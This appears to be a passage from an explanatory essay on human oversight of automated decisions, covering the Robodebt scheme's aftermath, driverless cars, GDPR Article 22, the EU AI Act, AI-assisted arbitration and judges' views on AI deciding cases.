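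Holding individuals responsible took even longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution, because their admissions during the investigation were not admissible in a criminal court. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, dealt with a new settlement for the victims after new evidence from the Royal Commission had undone the original one.

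People often cite Robodebt to argue for keeping people in charge of automated decisions, but it also shows that a person who has to follow a bad rule can do as much harm as a program, though more slowly. The old method, in which an officer telephoned the employer, was clearly better than the automated one. But in a manual version that the department ran in 2015, staff relied on the same tax figures as the program when people did not respond.

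The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended safeguards for automated decisions but did not recommend that an official make every decision. It wanted governments to explain the automated process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and technical faults.

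### What better technology could fix

Robodebt combined four problems that people often treat as a single problem with machines: its facts were unreliable, it repeated errors at scale, people had no way to contest its reasons, and it lacked the authority to decide.

Technology can help most when the facts are unreliable. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, and the benefits agency can use those figures instead of a yearly average. Better sensors would similarly help a car that fails to detect a cyclist. Sensors help less with working out what someone intends, such as whether a man digging beside a road is burying a bomb.

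Large-scale errors could become either rarer or worse. A company can test new software on a few cars first and correct a mistake across its whole fleet overnight, whereas retraining a million human drivers would be impossible. But an update can also spread a mistake overnight. Robodebt's managers went from about 1,000 people in the last part of a limited release to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating their earlier trials, and better computing would not have prevented that haste.

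Better methods for tracing how a trained network reached its answer would make its reasons easier to contest, but even with a perfectly transparent system, people would need an institution that listens to their complaints. Robodebt's central rule was a single division that any accountant could have explained. People could not contest it because the department didn't tell them about it and ignored the tribunals that rejected it.

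However much a machine improves technically, only people can give it authority to decide, usually through legislation, and that authority has limits. Australian law let officials use computer programs to make social security decisions, but it did not let them invent a new way of calculating income. A legislature could authorise an AI judge, but Afrouzi would still object to its reasons, and Chesterman would still ask whom the public could hold to account.

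### When there is no time to ask

A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in five seconds. If a child runs into the road, nobody can review the video and approve an emergency stop before the car reaches her. A person can decide in advance how the car should respond, or judge afterwards whether it responded properly, but a rule that someone must approve the decision itself would ban driverless cars.

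Such a ban might lead to more deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars eventually reduced that by a quarter, refusing them would mean about 10,000 additional deaths a year. The families of those people could also demand a justification, and telling them that a human being made the mistake would be a poor one.

This reply assumes that the cars are safer and that the benefit reaches the people who bear the risk. A fleet could reduce deaths overall by protecting its passengers, but still kill more cyclists. The engineers' general justification would then fail for the cyclists, who could say the company had made them less safe for other people's benefit.

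The same reasoning is weaker for judges, because people would have to agree on a theory of justice before they could count wrong sentences, and they can count crashes without one. Convicting an innocent person is closer to a crash. If a machine were reliably better than a jury at detecting false testimony, an innocent defendant would have good reason to want it, though he could still ask for a person to decide what should follow from the facts.

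Requiring a person's approval also does not guarantee that the person will think about the decision. An official who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has a little over a minute for each. The remote worker in Austin had only one question to answer, and still wrongly told a driverless car that it was not facing an active school bus. Human approval is worth most when the person has time, information that the machine lacks, and real freedom to refuse. People can usually have all three when deciding a prison sentence or planning an attack on a building, but not when a car must brake in an emergency.

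### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly agreed. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

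The word "solely" could have made the article easy to avoid, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer produced. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The right to human intervention works well for a refused loan, which a person can reconsider the following week, but it is of little use to someone a car has already hit.

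The EU's AI Act deals with courts more directly. It classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used similarly in arbitration. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. Legislators have postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it does not regulate the weapons that prompted Heyns's objection.

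Arbitration, in which parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, may adopt AI sooner than the courts. In his lecture, Posner pointed to a system from the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that administers such cases. The system launched in November 2025 for construction disputes argued only in writing. It assesses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. Both sides must agree to use the system, and the stakes are financial. Their consent largely answers the objection about authority, but a criminal defendant has no comparable choice.

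Senior judges mostly expect to keep deciding the cases that matter most. John Roberts, the American chief justice, predicted in his report for 2023 that "human judges will be around for a while". His example was a judge assessing whether a defendant is sincere, when a shaking hand or a change of tone may matter. This is not the best example, because in experiments people correctly tell lies from truth only about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

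Geoffrey Vos, speaking in 2023 as the head of civil justice in England and Wales, was more willing to let machines decide some cases, as long as people knew about it and could appeal to a human judge. But he doubted that people would ever accept a machine's decision on intensely personal matters such as the welfare of children. Chinese judges already work with some of the most extensive court software in the world, but the Supreme People's Court instructed courts in 2022 that AI must never decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and that the judge remains responsible for the result.
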